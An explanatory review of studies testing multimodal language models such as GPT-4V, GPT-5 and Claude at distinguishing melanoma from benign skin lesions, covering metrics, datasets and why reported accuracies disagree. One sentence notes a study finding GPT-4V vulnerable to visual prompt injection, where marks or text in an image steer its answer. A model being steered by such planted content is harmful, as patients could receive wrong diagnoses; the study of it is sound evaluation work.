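# Multimodal language models for telling melanoma from benign skin lesions

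## What does it mean to classify a skin lesion from an image?

Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment-producing cells. Surgeons can usually cure it if they catch it early, but early melanomas often look like harmless moles. Since OpenAI released GPT-4V in 2023, researchers have been testing whether general-purpose multimodal large language models (multimodal LLMs) can tell the two apart from a picture. These models take images as well as text and answer in text. In a typical test, a researcher attaches a picture of a lesion (any spot or growth that stands out from the skin around it), types a question, and compares the answer with a diagnosis doctors have already made.

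Classifying a lesion means putting it into one of a fixed set of categories. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs the largest public collection of skin images, distinguished two versions of this task in the rules of its 2018 competition. The first is naming the specific disease, which matters because different diseases need different treatment, and the second is making a yes-or-no decision about whether to take a biopsy. Sorting melanoma from benign lesions resembles the biopsy decision but is narrower, since a doctor would also want to biopsy a suspected basal cell carcinoma, a more common skin cancer. A perfect score at telling melanoma from benign lesions would therefore not show how well a model handles basal cell carcinoma.

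### Melanoma and the lesions that resemble it

According to the National Cancer Institute's *Common Moles, Dysplastic Nevi, and Risk of Melanoma*, melanoma starts in the melanocytes, the cells that make skin pigment, and can spread to the lungs, liver, bones or brain. The National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance* estimates 112,000 new cases and 8,510 deaths in the United States in 2026. Five-year relative survival, which excludes deaths from other causes, is 100.0% for melanoma that has not spread at diagnosis, 76.0% if it has reached nearby lymph nodes, and 34.0% if it has reached distant organs. Part of this gap probably exists because slow-growing tumors are easier to catch early, so the figures somewhat overstate the benefit of finding a given tumor sooner. They still explain why doctors generally consider a missed melanoma worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

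The lesion people most often confuse with melanoma is the nevus, or benign mole. Most adults have between 10 and 40 of them. A common nevus is usually under 5 millimeters wide, round or oval, and evenly colored, which makes it fairly easy to tell from melanoma. But about 1 in 10 Americans has at least one dysplastic nevus, which tends to be larger, with mixed colors and an irregular edge that fades into the skin. Dysplastic nevi seldom turn into melanoma, and most melanomas grow in skin that looked normal before. The classifier's task is therefore to identify whether the lesion in the picture is a melanoma now, which is a separate problem from predicting which moles will become one.

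Seborrheic keratosis is the other common source of confusion. The American Academy of Dermatology describes it as a harmless growth, usually tan or brown, that can look warty or like a dab of candle wax. Doctors recognize most of these growths at a glance, but some melanomas look like them. *Characterizing Malignant Melanoma Clinically Resembling Seborrheic Keratosis Using Deep Knowledge Transfer* notes that none of the typical signs of seborrheic keratosis under magnification is unique to it. *Morphologic Mimickers of Seborrheic Keratoses* gives counts of melanomas found in tissue that doctors had sent to the laboratory as seborrheic keratosis: 2 among 527 specimens in one series, 12 among 4,361 in another, and 61, or 0.66%, in a third. These low rates cover only growths that someone chose to remove, and nobody knows the rate among the many that doctors diagnose by eye and leave alone.

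Doctors teach patients to look for melanoma with five signs, abbreviated ABCDE. The wording here follows the American Academy of Dermatology's *What to look for*:

- **Asymmetry:** one half of the spot is unlike the other.
- **Border:** the edge is irregular, scalloped or poorly defined.
- **Color:** the color varies from one area to the next, with shades of tan, brown or black, or areas of white, red or blue.
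- **Diameter:** most melanomas are wider than 6 millimeters at diagnosis, though some are smaller.
- **Evolving:** the spot looks different from the rest, or its size, shape or color is changing.

The signs are only a guide. Some melanomas show only one or two of them, according to the National Cancer Institute, and a dysplastic nevus can show several. The signs also fit poorly with how researchers test AI models, because a single picture cannot show change over time and a cropped picture without a ruler does not show size. The model can then use only asymmetry, border, color and any finer structure visible in the image.

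Settling the diagnosis requires histopathology, in which a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. An image alone can't settle it. Researchers in this field therefore usually use the histopathology result as the reference standard, the answer they check the model's classification against.

### Clinical photographs and dermoscopic images

Researchers use two kinds of image. A clinical photograph is an ordinary close-up of the skin, such as a patient might take with a phone. A dermoscopic image is taken through a dermoscope, an illuminated magnifying lens that dermatologists hold to the skin. The dermoscope uses polarized light or a layer of fluid between lens and skin to remove surface reflections, which would otherwise hide structures in the deeper layers. ISIC cites earlier research in which experts diagnosed more accurately with dermoscopy than with standard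 photographs, though the benefit depends on knowing how to interpret those structures.

Human readers also make different mistakes with the two kinds of picture. Argenziano (2026), in *Comparative and complementary diagnostic value of dermatoscopy and clinical close-up photography*, reports an online study in which 283 participants diagnosed 1,567 pairs of images, each pairing a dermoscopic image with a clinical close-up of the same lesion. With the dermoscopic image alone, readers caught more of the malignant lesions but mistook more nevi for something else. A person's score on dermoscopic images is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do on phone photographs, and there is no obvious reason to expect a language model to be different.

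### How a multimodal LLM produces an answer

*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Melanoma* (Zarfati, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design of a multimodal language model as an image encoder, a language model, and an interface that connects them.

The encoder first cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. If the picture is 224 pixels on each side and each patch is 16, the grid has 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. The encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers, then revises each list using all the others. A calculation called attention determines how strongly each patch influences every other patch. This combines information from the left and right edges of a mole, which is necessary for judging asymmetry. Boostani, Lallas and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma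 from nevi*, suggest that this whole-image view may help newer models, but caution that the exact encoders in the versions they tested, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are not public. This paragraph therefore describes the general type of encoder.

Next, the interface converts the lists of numbers into the format that the language model uses for words, so the model's input contains both the picture and the typed question. The language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The model replies "melanoma" because those tokens were probable given the picture and the question.

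A setting called temperature controls how much chance can affect which token the model selects. At 0 the model takes the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes takes less probable ones. *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* (2025) compared the default of 1.0 with 0 and found almost no difference in the overall results, with 65.1% of melanomas detected at the default and 64.8% at 0.

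This procedure does not require the model to measure the lesion's border or work through the ABCDE signs. The model may well describe an irregular border, but it generates that description in the same way as the classification, and the description is not a record of how it reached the classification.

### How a convolutional neural network differs

Before multimodal LLMs, most automated diagnosis relied on the convolutional neural network (CNN), an image classifier trained on labeled pictures for one task. A CNN applies small mathematical filters across the image in successive layers to extract features such as edges, textures and larger patterns. It outputs a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list and produces no text.

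The rules of the ISIC competition of 2018 show what one can do with such a score. Entrants submitted seven numbers between 0 and 1 for every image, one for each of seven diagnoses, and the organizers treated 0.5 as the line between no and yes. A team whose program produced raw scores on some other scale could convert them with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here x is the raw score, a stretches or compresses the scale, and b is the threshold. When x equals b, the exponent is zero, e^0 is 1, and the result is 0.5. The choice of b therefore sets how suspicious a lesion has to look before the program flags it. ISIC advised teams to set b where they expected to catch 89% of cases. A clinic that wanted to catch more could lower b without changing the network, but it would get more false alarms.

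A user who gets a one-word answer from a multimodal LLM has no such control. The user can reword the question or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. But that percentage is also generated text, and someone would have to check it against many confirmed diagnoses before treating it like a CNN's score.

### Measuring the answers

Suppose a test set contains 50 melanomas and 50 benign lesions. The table gives results for two hypothetical models and for a rule that answers "melanoma" for every image.

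| | Melanomas called melanoma | Benign lesions called benign | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Model B | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 60% | 80% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Always "melanoma" | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the model calls melanoma, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it calls benign. Neither means much alone, since the rule in the last row is useless despite its perfect sensitivity.

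Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The useless rule gets 50% here, so 50% is the baseline for accuracy on a set like this one, and 70% is less impressive than it sounds. The baseline depends on the mix of lesions. HAM10000, a collection that many of these studies use, has 1,113 images of melanoma and 6,705 of nevi. On those images, a rule that always answered "nevus" would be right 85.8% of the time and would miss every melanoma.

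Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging sensitivity and specificity, which gives the always-"nevus" rule 50% again. In the table it equals plain accuracy because the two groups are the same size. The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It carries the same information as balanced accuracy on a different scale, where 0 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

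Models A and B have the same accuracy and Youden index, but they would affect patients quite differently. Model A misses 5 melanomas and raises 25 false alarms, while Model B misses 20 and raises 10. They have different operating points, meaning that they strike different balances between missing melanomas and raising false alarms. Real models differ this much. On dermoscopic images, Boostani and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 96.5% and a specificity of 53.7% for ChatGPT-4o, against 56.4% and 98.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Youden indices are about 0.50 and 0.55, so a reader who saw only those would think the two models nearly interchangeable.

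With a CNN, researchers can try every possible threshold. Each threshold gives a sensitivity and a specificity, and plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for all of them traces a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every melanoma scores higher than every benign lesion.

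A model that only answers yes or no produces a single point on that plot. If that point is joined to the two corners with straight lines, the area under them is (sensitivity + specificity) / 2, which is the balanced accuracy. For Models A and B it is 0.70. An AUC for a language model adds information beyond balanced accuracy only if the researchers obtained graded scores from the model.

Some studies use a looser test that requires three diagnoses and gives credit if the right one is among them. None of the measures above gives the probability that a flagged lesion is melanoma (the positive predictive value), because that also depends on prevalence, the share of lesions in a given setting that are melanoma.

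### Where the test images come from

Most research groups run these tests on public image collections rather than photographs of their own patients. The meaning of a score depends partly on how the collection's makers confirmed their diagnoses.

The ISIC Archive contains 53 public datasets, according to Kurtansky's *From Principles to Practice*, which dates the collaboration behind the archive to 2013. Hospitals and clinics in many countries contribute the images, and ISIC screens them for privacy and quality. ISIC lists 1,203,225 images, of which 549,571 are public. Most of the public images are not dermoscopic. *IMA++* (2025) counts somewhat more than 120,000 that are. Another 401,059 are small crops from three-dimensional photographs of the whole body, which ISIC released for its 2024 competition. Two studies that both use "images from the ISIC Archive" may therefore have tested on very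 different kinds of images.

HAM10000, a part of the archive, has a better-documented history. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 dermoscopic images gathered at two sites over 20 years. One was the dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna, a referral center for people at high risk of melanoma. The other was Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia, where many patients have severe sun damage. The images fall into seven classes, including melanoma, nevi, and a "benign keratosis" class of 1,099 images that includes seborrheic keratosis. The set contains 7,470 distinct lesions, according to ISIC's *Challenge 2018*, because it often shows one lesion at several magnifications or angles.

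Histopathology confirmed the diagnosis for 53.3% of the HAM10000 images. For the rest, the team accepted other evidence that a lesion was benign. They counted a nevus as benign if it had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. Confocal microscopy, which images living skin at near-cellular resolution, confirmed some benign keratoses on the face. The team accepted other lesions as benign because two experts independently judged the images unmistakably benign.

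ISIC states that histopathology confirmed every malignant case in HAM10000, so only benign cases lack that confirmation. If the actinic keratosis class (sun-induced growths that can progress to cancer) is counted as malignant, the published totals imply that a pathologist confirmed only about 42% of the benign images. *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* describes HAM10000 as histopathology-verified, but most of its benign lesions were not verified that way.

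This probably affects the difficulty of the test more than the correctness of the labels. Two experts who agree that a lesion is plainly benign are unlikely to be wrong, but such a lesion may also be easy for a model to classify. Tschandl and colleagues also excluded lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, out-of-focus pictures, lesions without pigment, and melanomas under the nails. Each exclusion makes sense for a training set, which is what they were building, but together they make the images easier to classify than the lesions seen in a clinic.

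*MILK10k* (2025) presents 10,480 images of 5,240 lesions, with a clinical close-up and a dermoscopic image of each. Doctors thought the lesions might be cancer, or the lesions resembled it. The images came from Vienna, Queensland, Ankara, the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and an independent researcher in Skopje. Doctors had biopsied or removed 95.7% of the lesions, so nearly every label is based on histopathology. ISIC sorts the lesions into 11 broad categories and records skin tone on a six-step scale, with most patients in the middle of the range.

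Doctors do not usually remove a mole that looks ordinary, so the benign lesions that MILK10k confirms by pathology are mostly ones that worried somebody. The same model could easily have a lower specificity on MILK10k than on HAM10000, where many of the nevi came from routine monitoring and were never examined by a pathologist.

MILK10k also has a separate test set, ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark*, with image pairs for 479 more lesions. The organizers keep the diagnoses hidden. HAM10000 and its labels, by contrast, have been on the open internet since 2018, so a language model may have been trained on some of those images and their diagnoses.

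## Was GPT-4V really 85% accurate?

Cirone, Akrout and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4V correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about melanomas and moles. They concluded that it "can accurately differentiate between benign and melanoma lesions." Three other groups each tested models from the same period on 100 or 200 images, and the model's first diagnosis was correct for 36% to 65.5% of them. Most of this gap probably arises because the groups counted different things. The 85% is a share of answers to varied questions about an unstated number of lesions, so it is a poor guide to how often GPT-4V would correctly classify a new lesion.

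All of these results are for older models, and researchers have since tested later ones. *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* reused the 100 images from one of the early studies. *From ABCD to AI* (Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 on 100 clinical photographs.

### The questions behind the 85%

Cirone's team took pictures of melanomas and nevi from the website DermNet, dermatology textbooks, and the MClass-D test collection. They wrote 20 text prompts, paired each with 3 images, and ran the 60 combinations on GPT-4V and on LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an open-source model. They deleted the chat before each prompt so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. GPT-4V's 85% corresponds to 51 right answers out of 60, and LLaVA's 45% to 27.

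It is unclear what kind of images these were. The letter calls them "macroscopic," which normally means ordinary photographs. But Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019), who built the collection, called its dermoscopic half MClass-D and its clinical photographs MClass-ND in *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists*. Either some of the images were dermoscopic or the letter names the wrong half.

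Many of the prompts were about the ABCDE signs. The model had to tell a melanoma from a benign lesion when the two images were alike in one respect, such as color. If it still found the melanoma, it must have used another feature or guessed. GPT-4V found the melanoma in all six of these tests: asymmetry, border, color, diameter, color and diameter together, and evolution. LLaVA missed it when the diameters matched and when both color and diameter matched. Cirone and colleagues inferred that LLaVA relied more on color and size than on symmetry and border. The evidence about color is shaky, though, because they report in their results table that LLaVA found the melanoma when only color matched, but count the same test as a failure in their discussion.

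Comparing two lesions is also easier than judging one. A model that calls every mole a melanoma when it sees them one at a time might still pick the more suspicious of a pair. Success on these tests therefore doesn't show that the model would classify a harmless mole as benign.

The team then darkened a benign lesion without changing its other features, and both models called it melanoma. Both correctly identified a darkened melanoma but made mistakes in describing its other features. When the team lightened a melanoma, GPT-4V still identified it and recognized the alteration, while LLaVA did neither. The error on the darkened benign lesion is probably the most useful result in the letter. Poor lighting can also darken a mole in a phone photograph, so the same error could plausibly cause false alarms outside the laboratory.

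Other prompts tested the models on altered images. When the team drew red lines around the edge of a nevus, LLaVA described the lines as sunburned skin, while GPT-4V recognized them as annotations. When the team rotated an image, LLaVA treated it as a new picture. GPT-4V answered that it could not tell the rotated image from the original, which the team counted as correct.

A companion study by Akrout, Cirone and Vender, also from 2024, ranked the two models in the opposite order on altered images. It used 55 prompts, and according to Zarfati and colleagues, GPT-4V was more vulnerable than LLaVA to visual prompt injection (text or marks in an image that steer the model's answer). The two studies may have used different alterations, but if the ranking can reverse like this, a handful of examples is not enough to establish which model is more robust. Zarfati and colleagues treat the companion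 study as consistent with the letter because GPT-4V did better overall in both, but the two share authors and image sources, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

### Why 60 answers are not 60 cases

Suppose a researcher asks a model 20 questions about one obvious melanoma. The model will probably get most of them right, but the researcher will have learned about only one lesion. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that repeated answers to the same question are not independent, and that answers to related questions may not be either. On one reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the margin of error.

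Medical statisticians have long known about this mistake. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* quotes the statistician Altman's warning that ignoring repeated measurements on the same patient "results in multiple counting of individual patients."

A formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives a sense of the size of the problem:

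design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers about each image, and ρ measures how strongly the correctness of those answers is correlated. It is 0 when answers about the same image are no more alike than answers about different images, and 1 when the model gets all the questions about an image right or all of them wrong. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information.

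The team did not report in its letter how many different lesions it used. If it used the same three images for all 20 prompts, then n is 20. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 10.5, and the 60 answers are worth about 6 independent ones. They are worth about 21 if ρ is 0.1 and 3 if ρ is 1. The variety of the tests suggests that the team used more than three lesions, which would raise the effective sample size. With 20 lesions, three answers about each, and ρ at 0.5, the 60 answers would be worth 30 independent ones.

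If the answers were independent, the usual 95% margin of error on 85% would be about 9 percentage points either way. With only 6 effective answers, it would be 29 points, which puts the upper end of the range at 114%. That is impossible, so the method doesn't work here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and *GYROval* says the correction for grouped answers needs about 50 groups to be reliable. The totals in the letter are therefore not enough to calculate a trustworthy margin of error.

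Sensitivity and specificity cannot be calculated from the letter. Zarfati and colleagues point out that it does not give separate counts of right and wrong answers for melanomas and benign lesions. They also note that it does not state how many people graded the answers or what expertise they had.

If half the combinations showed melanomas, an accuracy of 85% would fit any sensitivity from 70% to 100%. If 51 combinations showed melanomas and 9 showed benign lesions, always answering "melanoma" would give exactly 85% accuracy and zero specificity. There is no evidence that GPT-4V behaved like this, but melanoma was the right answer in most of the tests tabulated in the letter, so the proportion of melanomas matters when interpreting the accuracy. Some of the tests, like the one with the red lines, did not depend on a diagnosis.

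The problem is that the letter derives a single accuracy figure from many prompts tried on the same few images. Such tests are a reasonable way to find out whether wording or color changes an answer, which is what much of the letter is about.

### Three tests with more lesions

Shifai, van Doorn and colleagues used a more conventional design in *Can ChatGPT Vision Diagnose Melanoma?* (2024). They took 100 dermoscopic images from the ISIC Archive, 50 of melanomas and 50 of benign nevi, all confirmed by histopathology. They uploaded each image to ChatGPT and asked, "What is the top 3 differential diagnosis?" A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain what a doctor sees. The model's first answer was melanoma for 16 of the 50 melanomas and the correct benign diagnosis for 20 of the 50 nevi, giving a sensitivity of 32%, a specificity of 40% and an accuracy of 36%.

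GPT-4V could name any skin condition, so these figures should not be compared with a coin flip between two options. A wrong benign diagnosis counted as an error. When the team scored only whether the first diagnosis was malignant or benign, sensitivity rose to 46% and specificity to 78%. GPT-4V gave 39 of the 50 nevi a benign first diagnosis but correctly identified only 20, so the 40% specificity does not mean that it called 60% of nevi malignant. Even by this looser measure, it missed many melanomas, giving 27 of the 50 a benign first diagnosis.

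Liu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Claude 3 Opus and ChatGPT With GPT-4 in Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, also drew 100 dermoscopic images with histopathology from the ISIC Archive. They too asked for three diagnoses, but their prompt told the models to "focus on distinguishing between melanoma and benign nevi." The first diagnosis was correct for 56% of images with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 48% with ChatGPT, a difference that could be due to chance. In classifying lesions as malignant or benign, Claude 3 Opus was 64% accurate, with a sensitivity of 47.1% and a specificity of 81.6%. ChatGPT was 44% accurate, with a sensitivity of 45.1% and a specificity of 42.9%. The paper states that there were 50 melanomas and 50 nevi, but its percentages fit 51 and 49, an error that hardly affects the results.

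Perlmutter, Milkovich and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the three studies, *Beyond the Surface*. In August 2024 they gave GPT-4 all 200 dermoscopic images in PH2, a collection from a hospital in Matosinhos, Portugal, and recorded the first of its three diagnoses. The images show 40 melanomas, 80 common nevi and 80 atypical nevi. GPT-4 identified 21 of the melanomas, a sensitivity of 52.5%, and called 50 of the 160 nevi melanoma, a specificity of 68.75%. Its accuracy was 65.5%, while never answering "melanoma" would have been right on 80% of the images. The paper's abstract gives a specificity of 72.5% and an accuracy of 68.5%, but the counts in the body support the lower figures.

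The PH2 labels come from doctors' clinical diagnoses, not histopathology, so the study measured how often GPT-4 agreed with doctors. If a doctor mistook an early melanoma for an atypical nevus and GPT-4 called it melanoma, the study would have counted that as a false alarm.

The table gives the results for the first diagnosis in each study, with the letter's overall accuracy for comparison.

| Study | Model | Lesions | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
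|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirone and colleagues | GPT-4V | Not stated (60 answers) | Not stated | Not reported | Not reported | 85% |
| Cirone and colleagues | LLaVA | Not stated (60 answers) | Not stated | Not reported | Not reported | 45% |
| Shifai and colleagues | GPT-4V | 100 | Histopathology | 32% | 40% | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | 100 | Histopathology | 54.9% | 57.1% | 56% |
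| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4V | 100 | Histopathology | 56.9% | 38.8% | 48% |
| Perlmutter and colleagues | GPT-4 | 200 | Clinical diagnosis | 52.5% | 68.75% | 65.5% |

### Why the results disagree

The choice of benign lesions can greatly change a model's score. In the PH2 study, GPT-4 misclassified 11 of the 80 common nevi as melanoma, and 39 of the 80 atypical nevi. Its specificity was therefore about 86% on common nevi and 51% on atypical nevi, with the same prompt. Without the atypical nevi, the result would have been much better. Zarfati and colleagues criticize Shifai's study for having no intermediate lesions such as dysplastic nevi, which makes it easier than clinical practice. The textbook images in Cirone's letter may have been easier still, since textbooks tend to print clear examples.

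Case mix does not fully explain the differences between studies. Shifai and Liu both tested GPT-4V on about 50 nevi from the same archive, and its first diagnosis was benign for 78% of them in Shifai's study but 42.9% in Liu's. That difference is too large to be explained by chance in drawing 50 images. Liu's prompt mentioned melanoma and Shifai's did not, which may have made the model more likely to answer "melanoma." The two groups may also have drawn from different parts of a varied archive, or used different versions of ChatGPT. Nobody ran both prompts on the same images at the same time, so the published results can't separate these explanations.

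In all the studies with separate lesions, these models missed many melanomas. Sensitivity for the first diagnosis never exceeded 57% with any model, prompt or image set. The 85% accuracy figure gives no reason to doubt this, because a model could reach it with either high or fairly low sensitivity.

### How the 85% became a benchmark figure

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo* (Sattler, Chetla and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies below 60% for two later models tested on HAM10000 images. For comparison, it cites accuracies from earlier studies of 87.7% for Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial CNN, and 85% for "ChatGPT Vision." It cautions that these studies were much smaller, with 100 and 60 images. But 60 was the number of image-prompt combinations in Cirone's letter, and the number of images is unknown.

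The two studies in that comparison probably measured different things. Taken at face value, their results would mean that GPT-4V correctly classified 51 of 60 lesions, almost matching a purpose-built classifier, and that OpenAI's next models were far worse.

The letter's conclusion has spread along with its 85% figure. The letter's abstract states that both models accurately told benign lesions from melanoma, although LLaVA was right only 45% of the time. *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* repeats the conclusion for both models in its review of earlier work. The journal's page for *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models* lists 38 journal articles that cite it. Some citing authors have been more careful. In *Diagnostic performance of generative pretrained transformer -4 with vision technology*, Block, Powers and colleagues (2024) called the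 conclusions of Cirone and Shifai "discordant" and noted that both studies used small datasets. They went on to compare GPT-4V with dermatologists.

Shifai and colleagues provide a better early baseline for GPT-4V on a yes-or-no test like Sattler's. They found that GPT-4V was 62% accurate at telling malignant from benign lesions, based on 100 lesions that a pathologist had examined.

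## How often is a forced choice between melanoma and benign correct?

In tests published since 2025 that made models from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 choose between melanoma and benign, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was between 55% and 71%. Guessing would get 50%. Boostani and colleagues measured up to 85%, but their test was not strictly a forced choice because the models could name any diagnosis.

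Studies pose the question in different ways. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo* (Sattler and colleagues) presented each image as a multiple-choice exam question, with A for melanoma and B for no melanoma. *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* (Wang, Amugo and colleagues) had GPT-5 label each lesion malignant or benign. Andrei and colleagues asked three models for the same two labels and a confidence score. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) submitted each image three times to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026 and took the majority answer. *GPT Fusion* (Frederickson, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as a baseline for a system that combines several image classifiers.

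| Study | Published | Images | Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sattler and colleagues | March 2025 | HAM10000, dermoscopic: about 500 melanomas, 500 others | GPT-4 Turbo | 76.3% | 32.9% | 0.09 |
| | | Same | GPT-4o | 96.8% | 18.4% | 0.15 |
| Boostani and colleagues | September 2025 | Hospital, clinical: 159 melanomas, 276 nevi | GPT-4o | 90.6% | 79.4% | 0.70 |
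| | | Same | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6% | 90.6% | 0.70 |
| | | Hospital, dermoscopic: 115 melanomas, 257 nevi | GPT-4o | 96.5% | 53.7% | 0.50 |
| | | Same | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.4% | 98.8% | 0.55 |
| Wang and colleagues | November 2025 | ISIC, dermoscopic: 50 melanomas, 50 benign | GPT-5 | 56.0% | 72.0% | 0.28 |
| | | HAM10000, dermoscopic: 250 melanomas, 250 benign | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 76.8% | 0.42 |
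| Andrei and colleagues | April 2026 | ISIC, clinical: 50 malignant, 50 benign | GPT-5 | 48.0% | 82.0% | 0.30 |
| | | Same | Gemini 3 | 48.0% | 94.0% | 0.42 |
| | | Same | Grok 4 | 52.0% | 82.0% | 0.34 |
| *AI in Dermato-Oncology* | May 2026 | ISIC, dermoscopic: 26 melanomas, 26 nevi | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.5% | 65.4% | 0.27 |
| | | Same | GPT-5.4 | 38.5% | 76.9% | 0.15 |
| | | Same | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4% | 100% | 0.15 |
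| Frederickson and colleagues | August 2026 | Derm7pt: about 250 melanomas, 760 others | GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 60.6% | 0.33 |

The earlier tests of GPT-4, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus gave Youden indices between −0.12 and 0.29, where a negative index is worse than guessing. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* reports a pooled sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.2% for dermatologists across 11 prospective studies, which is a Youden index of 0.54. The comparison is rough because the lesions were different.

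### What counted as benign

The benign lesions varied between studies. Boostani's team used only nevi, as did the team that tested Claude Opus 4.7, though many of the nevi in the Claude test were atypical or dysplastic. Wang and colleagues included nevi as well as keratoses, dermatofibromas (firm, harmless nodules) and vascular lesions.

Sattler and colleagues compared melanoma with "not melanoma," which included basal cell carcinomas and actinic keratoses. They counted a false alarm when GPT-4o called a basal cell carcinoma melanoma, although basal cell carcinoma is also a cancer. Such errors explain little of the 18.4% specificity, because HAM10000 consists mostly of nevi. If the sample followed the collection's proportions, GPT-4o must have called at least three-quarters of the nevi melanoma, even if it also called all the other non-melanoma lesions melanoma.

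The size of this test is easy to misread. The letter says that the team selected "five-hundred melanoma and 'not melanoma' diagnoses," which Wang and colleagues took to mean 500 images in all. They drew 250 melanomas and 250 benign lesions to match. But the published confidence intervals are too narrow for that. The 95% margin of error on a sensitivity p measured on n melanomas is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

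For GPT-4 Turbo, p is 0.763 and the interval runs from 72.6% to 80.1%, a margin of about 3.75 percentage points. Solving for n gives 494. With 250 melanomas, the margin would have been 5.3 points, so the team almost certainly used about 500 images of each kind.

Some of those images may show the same lesion. The letter cites an "augmented" version of HAM10000 on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website, as their source. Augmenting a dataset usually means adding altered copies of its images, such as rotated or flipped ones. If the team's sample included multiple copies of the same lesion, the true margins of error would be wider than the published ones.

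GPT-5.5 also had to tell melanoma from everything else, including other cancers. Only about a quarter of the Derm7pt lesions were melanomas, so always answering "not melanoma" would have been right about 75% of the time, while GPT-5.5 was right 63.4% of the time. When Frederickson and colleagues grouped all cancers together and compared them with benign lesions, GPT-5.5's sensitivity rose to 84.2% and its specificity fell to 53.0%, a Youden index of 0.37. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, did much worse on that broader task. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 56.5% and a specificity of 55.2% on dermoscopic images of 460 MILK10k lesions. That gives an index of 0.12, which is close to guessing. Much of the difference between the two models may come from MILK10k's selection of worrying benign lesions.

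*ChatGPT-4o as a diagnostic tool for skin cancer* (2026) cannot provide a specificity because it included no benign lesions. Among its 90 patients with histopathology, the model correctly identified 84.6% of the melanomas but none of the cases of lentigo maligna, an early form of melanoma that the study counted separately. The model also recommended a biopsy for every lesion. That would be good advice for 90 cancers, but the study cannot show whether the model would recommend fewer biopsies for benign lesions.

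### From nearly always melanoma to nearly always benign

Melanomas made up half of the images in both tests. In Sattler's test, GPT-4o answered "melanoma" for about 89% of the images. It missed about 3% of the melanomas and called 82% of the other lesions melanoma. In the April 2026 test, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "malignant" for 4 of 52 images (8%). All 4 were invasive melanomas, but it missed the other 22.

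These operating points seem to depend largely on the model, because each model's results were similar across research groups, prompts and image sets. GPT-4o's sensitivity was higher than its specificity on all three of its image sets in the table, while GPT-5's was lower on all three of its sets. Three versions of Gemini, tested by three groups, always had a specificity of at least 90.6%.

The type of image still shifts the operating point, but the direction depends on the model. Boostani's team used the same prompt for clinical photographs and dermoscopic images, mostly of the same lesions. With dermoscopic images, GPT-4o misclassified more nevi as melanoma, and its specificity fell from 79.4% to 53.7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash instead identified fewer melanomas, and its sensitivity fell from 79.6% to 56.4%. The latter figure excludes the 12.2% of dermoscopic melanomas for which Gemini gave no diagnosis.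 Counting those as misses lowers its sensitivity to just under 50%.

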